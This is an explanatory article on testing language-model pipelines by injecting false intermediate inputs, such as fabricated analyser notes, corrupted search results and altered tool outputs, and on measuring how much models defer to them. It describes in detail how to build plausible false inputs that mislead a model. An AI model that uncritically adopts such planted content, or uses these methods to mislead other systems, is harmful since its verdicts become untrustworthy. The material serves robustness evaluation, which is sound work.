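# Testing language-model analysis pipelines with wrong or corrupted intermediate inputs

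## Analysis pipelines that use a language model, and how wrong inputs enter them

A model-assisted analysis pipeline is a chain of steps in which a language model uses the output of an earlier step to reach a judgement. In a standard example from software security, a static analyser, which examines code without running it, writes notes on the operations in a function that could go wrong. A language model then receives the function and the notes, and ends its answer with a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe". The notes are an intermediate input because they come from an earlier step, whereas the code is the raw material that the model has to judge.

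Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, built a pipeline of this kind for C and C++ code. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, their analyser lists the conditions that hold on every path leading to it, then any protection that the function itself fails to provide. In one example, from the multimedia project GPAC, a function uses a number, pps_id, to look something up in memory. The vulnerable version lets negative values through, and the analyser reports this in a note, while the repaired version rejects values below zero or above 255. The model could check the note against the code, which is in the same prompt.

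Working pipelines have more steps. GitHub describes one that its security team uses to sort alerts from its code analyser, CodeQL. A model first collects facts about each alert, such as which events can trigger the suspect code and with what permissions, and stores them as notes. Later tasks use the notes to reject alerts that match known causes of false positives. The task that writes the report works from the notes and returns to the source code only to copy snippets. Another task checks for missing or inconsistent information, which should catch a garbled note but could easily miss a coherent one that is wrong. A person reviews the result, and the team found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way. If the reviewer dismisses an alert and records why, the pipeline can use that reason in later cases, so the reason for a mistaken dismissal can also become a wrong input.

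Many things other than the analyser's notes can serve as the intermediate input. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, study web search results, the output of code run for calculations, and a second model's summaries of documents the first model has not seen. An earlier opinion can also be an intermediate input, such as a statement that an automated scan has already marked a function safe. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tests such cues on eight models. When a model grades answers to questions, the intermediate input is the answer key, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swaps the key for a different one to see whether the grades follow the new key.

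A language model can instead supply an input to a statistical method, which then produces the result. The input may be a prior, meaning a belief about the answer formed before examining the evidence. For example, causal discovery methods use data to work out which variables influence which, but they often leave the direction of an influence open, and a language model's opinion can settle it. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) treats such opinions as fallible and studies the consequences.

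### Wrong inputs without an attacker

Static analysers are designed to avoid missing bugs, so they allow for more paths through a program than it can really take and warn about combinations of events that never happen. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms of three common types from an analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent, and 328 of them were false. Developers there spend 10 to 20 minutes checking each alarm, which makes it appealing to give the job to a model. Liu and Gao point out that analysers can also make the opposite error and report a safeguard that does not exist.

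A false alarm is an input that wrongly indicates a problem, and a false assurance is one that wrongly indicates that there is no problem. Both terms describe the input the model receives, not the conclusion it reaches.

Answer keys mostly cause errors by being incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked 624 answers graded against a key and found 5 graded too leniently and 66 too strictly, the latter mostly because the key left out acceptable answers. Summaries can remove the information needed to catch an error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) models a chain in which one step states a false fact and the next bases a calculation on it. Later steps receive only the transformed text, which no longer contains the original claim that could have been looked up.

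Damaged evidence may not trigger an error message. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) ran 60 cases based on consumer complaints through a three-step pipeline, using clean, compressed, partly missing or contradictory evidence. In all nine comparisons, damaged evidence led to well-formed outputs slightly more often than clean evidence did, but the steps succeeded less often. The study is more useful as an example of the problem than as a measurement of it, because it ran one model, GLM-5.2, only once and its measure of success relies on a field in the model's own output.

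### An example from computer outages

A large online service consists of many small programs that call one another, and a fault in one produces symptoms in others. Root cause analysis means finding where the fault began. The raw measurements are too large for a language model's prompt, so an earlier step picks out the signals that look abnormal, scores them and passes the list to the model.

In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) examined this step on ten days of records from a banking system, covering 136 incidents. The step flags log entries that contain words such as "error" or "failure". Java programs regularly free memory they no longer need (garbage collection), and each time they write a log line containing "Allocation Failure". As a result, the step marked these logs on four servers as anomalous in 82 to 87% of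 the ten-minute periods when nothing was wrong. When the logs appeared during an incident, the server that wrote them was the cause in only 8 to 15% of cases.

Such a signal carries almost no information. Even if it appeared in every period with a fault, seeing it would multiply the odds of a fault by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

The same step flagged a memory reading in 97% of fault-free periods. Its baseline was the preceding five minutes, which is too short to show a full garbage collection cycle. A baseline from the whole fault-free record cut the figure to 4%. A reading of cache memory crossed the threshold in only 17 periods over the ten days, 13 of them during incidents. The prompt presented the two readings in the same format and did not indicate that the first was flagged routinely and the second rarely.

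The true cause was on the list in 99% of incidents but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%, yet the model often relied on the scores. Lee and colleagues collected 640 diagnoses from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in 76% of them the model gave a large anomaly score as the reason for its choice. In 68%, the answer departed from the model's own analysis of how the fault had spread.

To fix this, the researchers added to the prompt how often each metric and log signal fires in normal operation, and listed the components with the rarest signals first. With the new prompt and no training, the same model's rate of fully correct diagnoses rose from about 4% to 20%, averaged over three systems. The new prompt also included when each metric first became abnormal, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the frequencies alone. Further training raised the average to 33%.

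The faults behind these incidents were deliberate, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. Nobody planted the garbage collection logs.

### Counting the errors

Those right answers, called the ground truth, record which items are really faulty, and testers compare verdicts with them. The ground truth can come from a fault that somebody introduced on purpose, from a later repair that shows what was wrong with a piece of code, or from people's judgments. At Tencent, developers judged every alarm and a second set of reviewers re-examined it. Compared with the ground truth, each verdict on a piece of code falls into one of four cells.

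| | Verdict "vulnerable" | Verdict "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is faulty** | True positive | False negative |
| **Code is sound** | False positive | True negative |

The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the model wrongly flags. Recall is the share of faulty items that it finds, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses, or one minus recall. Each rate uses a single row of the table, so the false positive rate has a different denominator from the other two.

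Neither rate means much alone, since a model that answered "vulnerable" every time would have perfect recall. In Liu and Gao's tests without notes, one DeepSeek model found 45% of the vulnerable functions. Another, with its reasoning mode switched on, found 78% but cleared only 36% of the repaired versions. It found more mostly because it was readier to flag code in general, which a test set of only vulnerable code cannot reveal. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* can therefore report only recall on its 2,212 vulnerable Python and Java snippets, and measures the false positive rate on 435 C and C++ snippets that each have a sound counterpart.

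### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose a pipeline's notes are wrong for 5% of items, and the model judges 90% of items correctly when the notes are right. If wrong notes don't affect the model's accuracy, the pipeline's accuracy is also 90%. If the model judges only 30% of items correctly when the notes are wrong, the pipeline's accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30, or 87%. This three-point drop is easy to mistake for noise, even though wrong notes usually mislead the model.

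Published results tend to measure the performance of the whole pipeline. Du and colleagues found that a method combining static analysis with a language model removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms in the Tencent data while still finding most real bugs. That figure is what matters to a company with hundreds of alarms to clear, but it doesn't show what would happen if the analyser gave the method a wrong fact about which paths are possible. Liu and Gao criticise research that combines models with analysers for evaluating whole pipelines without isolating the effect of incorrect evidence. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of research on outage diagnosis, where studies mostly report final accuracy or efficiency and the use of several cooperating models makes it hard to tell which part failed. According to Yang and colleagues, benchmarks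 for models that use tools largely assume that the tools return correct information.

Testers use injection, which means deliberately replacing or adding an intermediate input that they know is false while keeping the item, the model and the task fixed. Any systematic change in the verdicts then comes from the input. Natural errors are less suitable because somebody has to check by hand whether each warning from a production analyser is true. The items with false warnings may also be harder, since code that confuses an analyser could well confuse a model.

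### Automation bias

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described this problem decades earlier. They called it automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on the aid's wrong advice without verifying it or despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

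*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. On average they estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, so overestimating its reliability does not explain their errors.

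The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was right on the other 88 events. Someone who saw only these totals would probably have recommended the aid.

Professional experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, and these figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions.

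*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) included that missing condition, a control without alerts. In the study, 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system that gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Every case contained one harmful prescription. The students overlooked it in 8.3% of cases with correct alerts, in 49.1% with no alerts, and in 77.8% when the system failed to warn about it. Losing the correct alerts therefore accounts for 40.8 of the 69.5 percentage points between the best and worst conditions, and the faulty system added the other 28.7. Errors of commission rose more steeply. Students withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of cases without alerts and in 64.3% when a false alert warned against it. The faulty system gave the false alert and missed the harmful prescription in the same case, so the false alert may have drawn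 some attention away from the real danger.

Liu and Gao apply the concept to language models, with the model in the position of the human user. A baseline is needed here too, because one of their DeepSeek models missed more than half of the vulnerable functions with no notes at all. A wrong verdict after a wrong note is therefore weak evidence by itself that the note caused the error. Yang and colleagues address this by selecting the items that a model answers correctly without a tool, then counting how often the model abandons the correct answer when given a corrupted result. Tests with injected inputs of any kind are used to find out when a wrong input changes a judgement that the model would otherwise have got right.

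## How a false input is built

To build a false input, a tester decides which step of the pipeline to corrupt, what to change there, how plausible to make the change, whether the model can disprove it, and what to compare the result with. The same error rate can mean different things depending on these choices, since missing a subtle error is more excusable than accepting an absurd one.

### The step and the change

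Retrieval pipelines, which answer questions from a collection of documents, have many steps where a fault can be injected. In a full pipeline, a rewriter rephrases the user's question and an embedder turns it into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A retriever uses these numbers to find similar passages, a reranker selects the best ones, and a language model called the generator writes the answer. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, labelled every step in 1,500 ordinary runs of five open-source pipelines. The generator was at fault in 329 runs and the embedder in only 10. Because natural faults would have taught them almost nothing about embedders, the researchers built an injector that can put a fault into a chosen step.

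A tester builds a false input by making small, specific changes to the data passed between the pipeline's components. The tester can add a wrong year to the rewritten question, misspell the key name before the embedder receives it, or remove the retrieved passages that contain the answer. The tester can also move those passages just below the reranker's cut-off, or surround them with passages about similar subjects before the generator reads them.

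Yang and colleagues likewise change only the content relevant to the answer. In their web search test, a separate model rewrites the results to give a false value and leaves unrelated results unchanged. It also removes the true answer from web addresses, where it could reveal the test. In their document summaries, they replace one main claim and require the new version to keep at least 85% of the original's content words.

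### Three grades of plausibility

For each of 418 factual questions, Yang and colleagues prepared three false answers. The most plausible is a real value that was once correct or is easy to confuse with the truth. For a question asking who the German chancellor is, they used Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The second is the correct answer to an unrelated question, here "11". The third is an invented name, here "Teslan Fengrave", or, for numbers and dates, an absurd value, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971. Every model gets the same false answers, so differences between models cannot come from some receiving more convincing ones.

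On average, 14 models adopted the confusable values 68% of the time, the unrelated ones 13% and the invented ones 37%, so the grades are not in strict order of believability. Models probably adopt an invented name more often than an unrelated value such as "11" because a name is at least the right kind of answer.

### Corrupting a calculation

With numbers, a tester can set the size of an error exactly. When a model in Yang and colleagues' test runs code to do a calculation, the test replaces each number o in the output with o′:

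o′ = s × o × r, or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here p controls the size of the error and s is either +1 or −1. If the true output is 250, p is 20 and s is +1, then r is 1.2 and the model receives either 300 or about 208.3. If s is −1, it receives −300 or about −208.3. Dividing by 1.2 lowers the number by only about 17%, but on a logarithmic scale this change is the same size as the 20% increase from multiplying by 1.2.

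For small errors, p lies between 1 and 100, and for large ones between 101 and 10,000. When p is 10,000, a value of 250 becomes 25,250 or about 2.5. The draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a small error is as likely to have a p below 10 as above it. The 300 problems are split equally among the four combinations of direction and sign, so the researchers can separate the effect of a wrong size from that of a wrong sign, which is easier to spot.

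The factor stays the same for a given problem, so running the code again gives the same wrong answer. The factor also applies to every number the code prints, so in the example with r = 1.2, a model that tested the tool by adding 1 and 1 could get 2.4.

### Whether the model can disprove it

A refutable input is a false input that the model could disprove using the material it was given. For example, Liu and Gao's fabricated guarantees about code are refutable because the prompt also contains the code. If a model accepts a refutable input, it has failed to check something it could have checked.

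Even a good model may be unable to detect a false input without the relevant source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources did not give one. Given only this reply, a judge (a model that checks another system's answers) found no error in three attempts. Given the sources as well, it identified a passage with a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

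Yang and colleagues' tests differ in this respect. A model can often do the arithmetic itself, but it can't check the summaries against the documents, which it isn't given. It can only compare them with what it remembers. Memory may help with the 15 nineteenth-century novels and 15 older papers, but not with the 15 papers that came out after every model's knowledge cutoff, so trusting a false summary of one of those is hardly a failure of judgement.

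In the search test, a model can search again, but the new results will contain the same false value. This makes the test harsher than ordinary web search, where a second query might well find the right answer.

### Stored transcripts and live injection

A tester can inject an error by editing the record of an earlier run. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, did this with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. They cut off recorded runs partway through, appended a faulty tool call (for example, one with a wrong parameter value), and measured whether the agent could recover and finish the task. This method saves computation because the earlier steps do not have to run again.

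An edited transcript may not match the state of the world. If an agent had cancelled the wrong order, the order would be gone, but adding the cancellation to the transcript leaves the order in place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that editing only the transcript measures the effect of what the agent sees. To include the error's effects on the world, the tester has to intervene before the error happens or change the transcript and the world together.

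Naveed and colleagues' injector introduces faults while the pipeline is running. The pipeline's calls to outside services go through a proxy, a program that relays messages, and the proxy alters the chosen call before passing it on. Later steps then react as they would to a real fault. If the rewritten question contains a wrong year, for instance, the retriever may find different passages.

A tester can also replay a recorded run up to a chosen point and let the system run live from there. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) does this by restarting the system and supplying the recorded result each time it calls a model or a tool. If a call does not match the record, the replay stops.

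Restarting a run can change its outcome by itself, so the test needs a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to test repairs rather than injected errors, but they need the same kind of control. They take a failed run, replace one of the agent's actions with a better one, and let the agent continue five times. They then repeat the procedure with the original action and subtract its success rate from that of the repaired runs, which removes any success due to luck or to the restart. *VERSE* (2026) uses a simpler check and injects a fault into a recorded run only if the run solves its task again when replayed unchanged.

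A restored state can differ from the original if the saved copy is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then compared runs restored from those states with the original runs. Runs restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. The final grade was the same throughout, so a tester who looked only at outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment did not use a language model, so it does not show how much such differences affect a model's behaviour.

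### Injected faults that disappear

Injecting a fault doesn't always make something go wrong. Naveed and colleagues altered 634 runs on questions that the pipeline had previously handled without a fault. Judge models that weren't told whether or where faults had been injected confirmed a fault at the intended step in only 345 runs. In the rest, the pipeline worked despite the change. For example, a reranker can demote one useful passage while others still supply the answer, and a generator may not use the distracting passages it receives.

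The researchers then chose 480 runs for their test set, 30 for each of 16 combinations of pipeline and step. They favored runs with a confirmed fault, which raised the share of such runs from 54% to 67%.

| Step | Injected runs | Confirmed faults | Confirmed faults with a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 60 | 60 | 17 |
| Embedder | 150 | 150 | 19 |
| Retriever | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Reranker | 60 | 29 | 26 |
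| Generator | 150 | 33 | 17 |

The share of injections that cause a fault differs between steps partly because of how the study defines a fault. A rewritten question with an added year is faulty by definition, so every such injection counts, and the rewriter's 100% is almost no evidence about the rewriter itself. For the generator, the injector changes only what the model reads, and a fault occurs only if the model then writes a bad answer. The generator's 22% is therefore some evidence of how well the models resist distraction.

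Keeping only the visible faults would make injections look more harmful than they are. Of the 33 confirmed generator faults, 17 (52%) came with a wrong answer. Those 17 cases are only 11% of all 150 injections, and even that is probably too high because the selection favoured confirmed faults.

The opposite mistake is to treat every injection as a fault. A fault detector would then be marked down for correctly passing a step whose output was sound despite the injection. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether each intended fault actually occurred. That check suits a test of fault detection, but a test of how often a false input changes a verdict should also keep the cases in which the verdict stayed the same.

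### Checking that the false content arrived

An agent that decides for itself when to search may answer from memory and never see the planted false value, in which case it has not resisted that value. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate adoption in the search test only from runs in which the model received a result containing the false value.

Counting questions where the false value never reached the model can change which model looks better. In a smaller test with 90 questions, the false value reached Grok 4.6 every time but reached Claude Sonnet 5 on only 60% of questions. When it did arrive, Grok adopted it 49% of the time and Claude 59%. Dividing by all 90 questions would have lowered Claude's figure to about 36% and made it look more resistant than Grok.

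The drawback of this correction is that if a model searches mainly when it is unsure, it will see the false value mostly on the questions it knows least about. It is therefore useful to report both how often the false value reached the model and how often the model then adopted it.

### What to compare the result with

Each kind of control rules out a different explanation for a changed verdict.

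| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No input | The model would have given this verdict anyway |
| A true input about the same matter | Any note about this matter would have changed the verdict |
| A true input about something else | Any extra text would have changed the verdict |
| An edit of style only | The rewording changed the verdict |

Comparing against no input is the easiest test to run, but it cannot show that the content of the input mattered. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) gave a model background text from a curated collection when it answered questions. Compared with no text, the true text improved its answers by 0.81 points on the study's rating scale, irrelevant text by 0.63, and fluent noise by 0.60. The study could not establish that the true text helped more than other text of similar length, although an added benefit of almost half a point is within its margin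 of error.

Liu and Gao's main comparison uses a matched control, in which the same item is judged with a true note about an operation in the code instead of a false one. The amount and position of the text stay much the same, so the two inputs differ mainly in whether the note is true. But a true note may also help the model, as the correct alerts did in the prescribing experiment, and part of the gap would then come from losing that help. A run without notes shows how large that part is. In this study it was small, since true notes about the relevant operations improved accuracy by only 4 to 6 percentage points in two configurations, and neither gain was statistically significant.

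They also tested true notes about other parts of the code, which changed accuracy by no more than one point. Irrelevant text can do more harm than that. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong source document of the same length, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A supposedly neutral document becomes a false input if the judge takes it to be the source of the answer, because the judge will then treat every mismatch as an error.

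One way to build a false input is to keep the form of a real one and remove its content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) does this to test whether models can use information about their own coding errors when they try again. It pairs each informative prompt with a placebo that has the same structure but no task-relevant content. Comparing the two shows whether the information helps or whether a second attempt in that format is enough.

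Writing a false input usually means rewording a true one, so style needs its own control. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a 2026 study of models as judges, a model makes one surface change to a scientific sentence without altering its claim. A separate check tests whether both versions state the same facts with the same scope, and the study discards pairs that fail. Sometimes wording doesn't matter. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) asked models to combine several reports into a probability, and replaced one report with either an exact copy or a paraphrase of another. For two models, Opus and Sol, using a paraphrase instead of a copy changed the result by at most 0.0006.

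A tester can also keep a false claim's wording the same and change only its apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models corrected the same wrong claims far more often when the claims seemed to come from a user or a tool than when they appeared in the models' own reasoning.

### Do built errors resemble natural ones?

The main objection to injecting faults is that models may respond differently to the ones that pipelines produce naturally. Naveed and colleagues' results give this some support. They asked two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to find a pipeline's faulty steps from its logs. Claude Code found 46% of the natural faults and 69% of the injected ones, while Codex found 40% and 74%. The researchers' own tool, RAGLog, found 78% and 86%, so testing only on injected faults would have made its advantage look much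 smaller.

The gap between detection rates for natural and injected faults was widest where the injector wrote the error itself. In the rewriter, Codex found 2% of natural faults but 82% of injected ones, many of which were just a wrong year. In the generator, the injector supplied distracting passages and the model made its own mistake. Codex found 25% of natural faults and 38% of injected ones there, and RAGLog found 75% of both. This suggests that testers get more realistic faults by creating the conditions for an error than by writing the error directly.

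Natural errors are often too scarce to use in place of constructed ones. *Tricky²* (2026) uses language models to add bugs to programs that people wrote. It acknowledges that naturally occurring model errors would be more realistic, but argues that collecting them at scale is infeasible because there is little information about which code a model wrote and researchers have limited access to codebases. It therefore treats injected bugs as a controlled baseline.

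Testers can also copy errors that real pipelines make. Many of Yang and colleagues' most plausible false answers were once correct for the same questions, like the answers an outdated web page would give. A test with built errors can show what a particular false input does, but not how often such inputs occur in practice.

The resemblance between artificial errors and a model's own can be measured. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 multiplication attempts in which a model had made a calculation error, generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each, and checked whether the model's actual error was among them. It nearly always was. This is a lenient test with 10,000 tries, but the generator also often gave the actual error a high probability. Yet training on the artificial errors failed to teach models to correct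 themselves, so a close match in content does not guarantee that a model will treat artificial and natural errors alike.

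## Measuring false positives, false negatives and deference

A constructed example shows why a single score is not enough. A model judges 1,000 items, 100 of which are faulty. Without notes, it finds 70 of the faulty items and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 sound ones. A tester then attaches the note "passed" to every item, as if an earlier check had cleared it.

| | No note | "Passed" on every item |
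|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Missed faults | 30 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged | 180 | 72 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.878 |
| Share of flagged items that are faulty (precision) | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The note's assurance is true for the 900 sound items and false for the 100 faulty ones. The note makes the model miss 20 more faults, but it also stops the model from flagging 108 sound items, so accuracy and precision both rise. A team that looked only at accuracy and precision would probably keep the note.

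The improvement in accuracy depends on how many items are faulty. If half the items were faulty, the same recall and false positive rates would make accuracy fall from 0.75 to 0.71, and if 37.5% were faulty, accuracy would not change. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of faulty items. Whether the note is worth adding depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, the note does more harm than good if a missed fault is more than 5.4 times as harmful as a wrongly flagged item.

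Testers need to measure both the false-positive and false-negative rates under every condition. If they tested only sound items, the note would look like an improvement, and they would miss the drop in wrong flags if they tested only faulty ones.

### The recall gap and the false positive gap

A tester can compare two opposite inputs, such as a report that an earlier scan marked the code "VULNERABLE" and a report that it marked the code "SAFE". *Words Speak Louder Than Code* defines two gaps for such pairs:

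recall gap = recall with the alarming input − recall with the reassuring input

false positive gap = false positive rate with the alarming input − false positive rate with the reassuring input

Positive gaps mean that the verdicts follow the inputs. If the recall gap is large and the false positive gap is close to zero, the alarming input helps the model find faults. If both are large, the model is mostly flagging more code whether or not it is faulty, which is the usual pattern in that study.

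The gap between two inputs doesn't show which one changed the result, so the study also uses a neutral prompt. In one test, the prompt attributed the code either to a senior security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. Compared with the neutral prompt, Mistral Small 3's recall was 17.5 points lower with the senior attribution and 6 points higher with the junior one. Most of the 23.5-point gap therefore came from trust in the senior engineer rather than suspicion of the junior developer.

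The study measures an input's usefulness as the rise in recall over the neutral prompt minus the rise in the false positive rate. This is easy to calculate, but a small drop in a model's willingness to flag code can lower recall much more than the false positive rate, or the reverse, depending on where the two rates started. In the constructed example, recall falls by 20 percentage points and the false positive rate by 12, so the score falls by 8 points even though the model may not have lost any ability.

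### Discrimination and readiness to flag

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a judge's ability from its willingness to give a particular answer. It assumes that each item provides some evidence of a fault and that the judge flags the item if the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence from sound items forms one bell curve, and the evidence from faulty items forms another with a higher average. The curves overlap, so any threshold produces some errors.

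The distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their spread, measures discrimination and has the symbol d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is the criterion, c. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the standard formulas to language models. For verdicts on faulty and sound items, they are:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

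c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842. A d′ of zero means the model cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. A higher c means the model flags items less readily.

Without the note, the model in the example has a d′ of 0.524 + 0.842, or 1.37, and a c of 0.16. With the note, z(recall) is 0 and z(false positive rate) is −1.405, which gives a d′ of 1.41 and a c of 0.70. The note hardly changed the model's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones, but it made the model much less likely to flag either kind. This is plausible, since an identical note on every item contains no information about which ones are faulty.

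Two models can have nearly the same accuracy but need opposite corrections. Dong and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models call a tool when they should, and found balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on cases that need the tool and its accuracy on cases that don't. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

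A change in c can be correct. If somebody tells a model that 20% of the items are faulty instead of 50%, the odds of a fault fall from 1:1 to 1:4, and an ideal judge would divide its odds for every item by four. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this kind of prior by asking models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, adjusted their odds by less than the stated change justified, while most versions with further training as assistants adjusted by more than it justified. For a prior about the whole set of items, a model's adjustment should therefore be compared with an ideal judge's, which is zero only if the prior deserves no weight.

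The criterion is also affected by a model's preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was a wise choice and then reversed the question, for example by asking whether it was a mistake. Four models favoured the answer "No", which accounted for most of their apparent reluctance to use tools. The other twelve remained reluctant after a correction for this preference. A tester who asks only "Is this code vulnerable?" cannot tell whether a model is reluctant to report vulnerabilities or prefers the word "No". The criterion also depends on a benchmark's mix of examples, so comparisons of c are safest between conditions that use the same items.

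### Limits of d′

If a model finds every fault or never flags a sound item, the z-score of that rate is infinite. To avoid this, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items. With this correction, finding 30 of 30 faults gives a z of 2.14, but finding 300 of 300 gives 2.94. A difference in d′ between two conditions with perfect recall can therefore come entirely from sample size.

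The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three small models answering factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its answer as the evidence. The evidence for correct answers was always more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones. The ratio s, the smaller spread divided by the larger, was between 0.52 and 0.84. If faulty code also produces more varied evidence than sound code, a suitable replacement for d′ is:

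d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(recall) − s × z(false positive rate)]

Cacioli prints this formula with s multiplying z(recall), which would be correct only if s were the inverse ratio. With an s of 0.6, the d_a in the constructed example falls from 1.25 to 1.02, so the note would have reduced discrimination after all. Estimating s requires confidence ratings or several thresholds applied to the same items, because one recall and one false positive rate per condition are not enough. Without these extra data, a small change in d′ is weak evidence that discrimination stayed the same, particularly if c changed a lot.

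A reliably negative d′ means that the model is treating evidence of soundness as evidence of a fault, or the reverse. Laubrock points out that a bias towards one answer cannot push d′ below zero, because it shifts the threshold for all items alike.

### Adoption and override

When the answer is a name or a number, a tester can check whether it contains the false value. Yang and colleagues use two rates:

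adoption rate = runs whose final answer uses the false content ÷ runs in which the model received it

override rate = the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without a tool

An item counts towards the override rate if at least two of the model's three answers without a tool are correct.

A high adoption rate doesn't prove that a model relies too much on its tools, because people give models search engines to find things the models don't know. A model may also produce an outdated false value from memory. The override rate, which largely avoids both problems, averaged 56% in the search test, compared with 68% for the adoption rate.

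The override rate leaves out the questions a model cannot answer alone, which are the main reason for giving it a tool. It also covers a different set of questions for each model. A model that can answer more questions will have more obscure ones in its set, and it may recall those answers less reliably. A fair comparison of two models would use only the questions both can answer. Some questions also enter the set by luck, since a model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly has a 22% chance of getting it right in at least two of three attempts.

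Both rates count only the planted content. If a corrupted result leads the model to a different wrong answer, neither rate rises. An answer that presents the true and false values without choosing between them doesn't count as adoption either, although it is less useful than the correct answer the model could have given. A model that ignored its tools would score zero on both rates, so testers also need to report accuracy with correct tool results.

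### Measuring movement towards a claim

Adoption is harder to interpret when there are only two possible verdicts, so Liu and Gao measure deference as the change from their matched control:

assurance shift = P(safe, given a false assurance) − P(safe, given true notes), on vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable, given a false alarm) − P(vulnerable, given true notes), on repaired functions

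asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Suppose false assurances raise the share of "safe" verdicts on vulnerable functions from 20% to 35%, and false alarms raise the share of "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired functions from 40% to 45%. The shifts are +0.15 and +0.05, and the asymmetry is +0.10. A negative shift means that the false note moved verdicts away from its claim. Each shift ranges from −1 to +1, and the asymmetry from −2 to +2.

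Liu and Gao introduced the measure because accuracy can make a model that flags most functions look resistant to both false alarms and false assurances. A model that already flags 95% of repaired functions can flag at most another 5% after a false alarm, so a small increase in errors doesn't show that it distrusted the alarm. It also tends to lose little recall after a false assurance, because it has a strong tendency to flag.

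The separate shifts do not solve this problem. When every answer contains a verdict, they are the changes in recall and in the false positive rate, signed so that a positive number means movement towards the claim. Taking the difference between them, the asymmetry, helps because a strong leaning towards one verdict often shrinks both shifts. If a model has a recall of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 0.90, and each kind of false note moves its threshold by half a unit towards the claim, the shifts are only +0.05 and +0.06. The asymmetry is close to zero, as it should be when both kinds of note influence the model equally.

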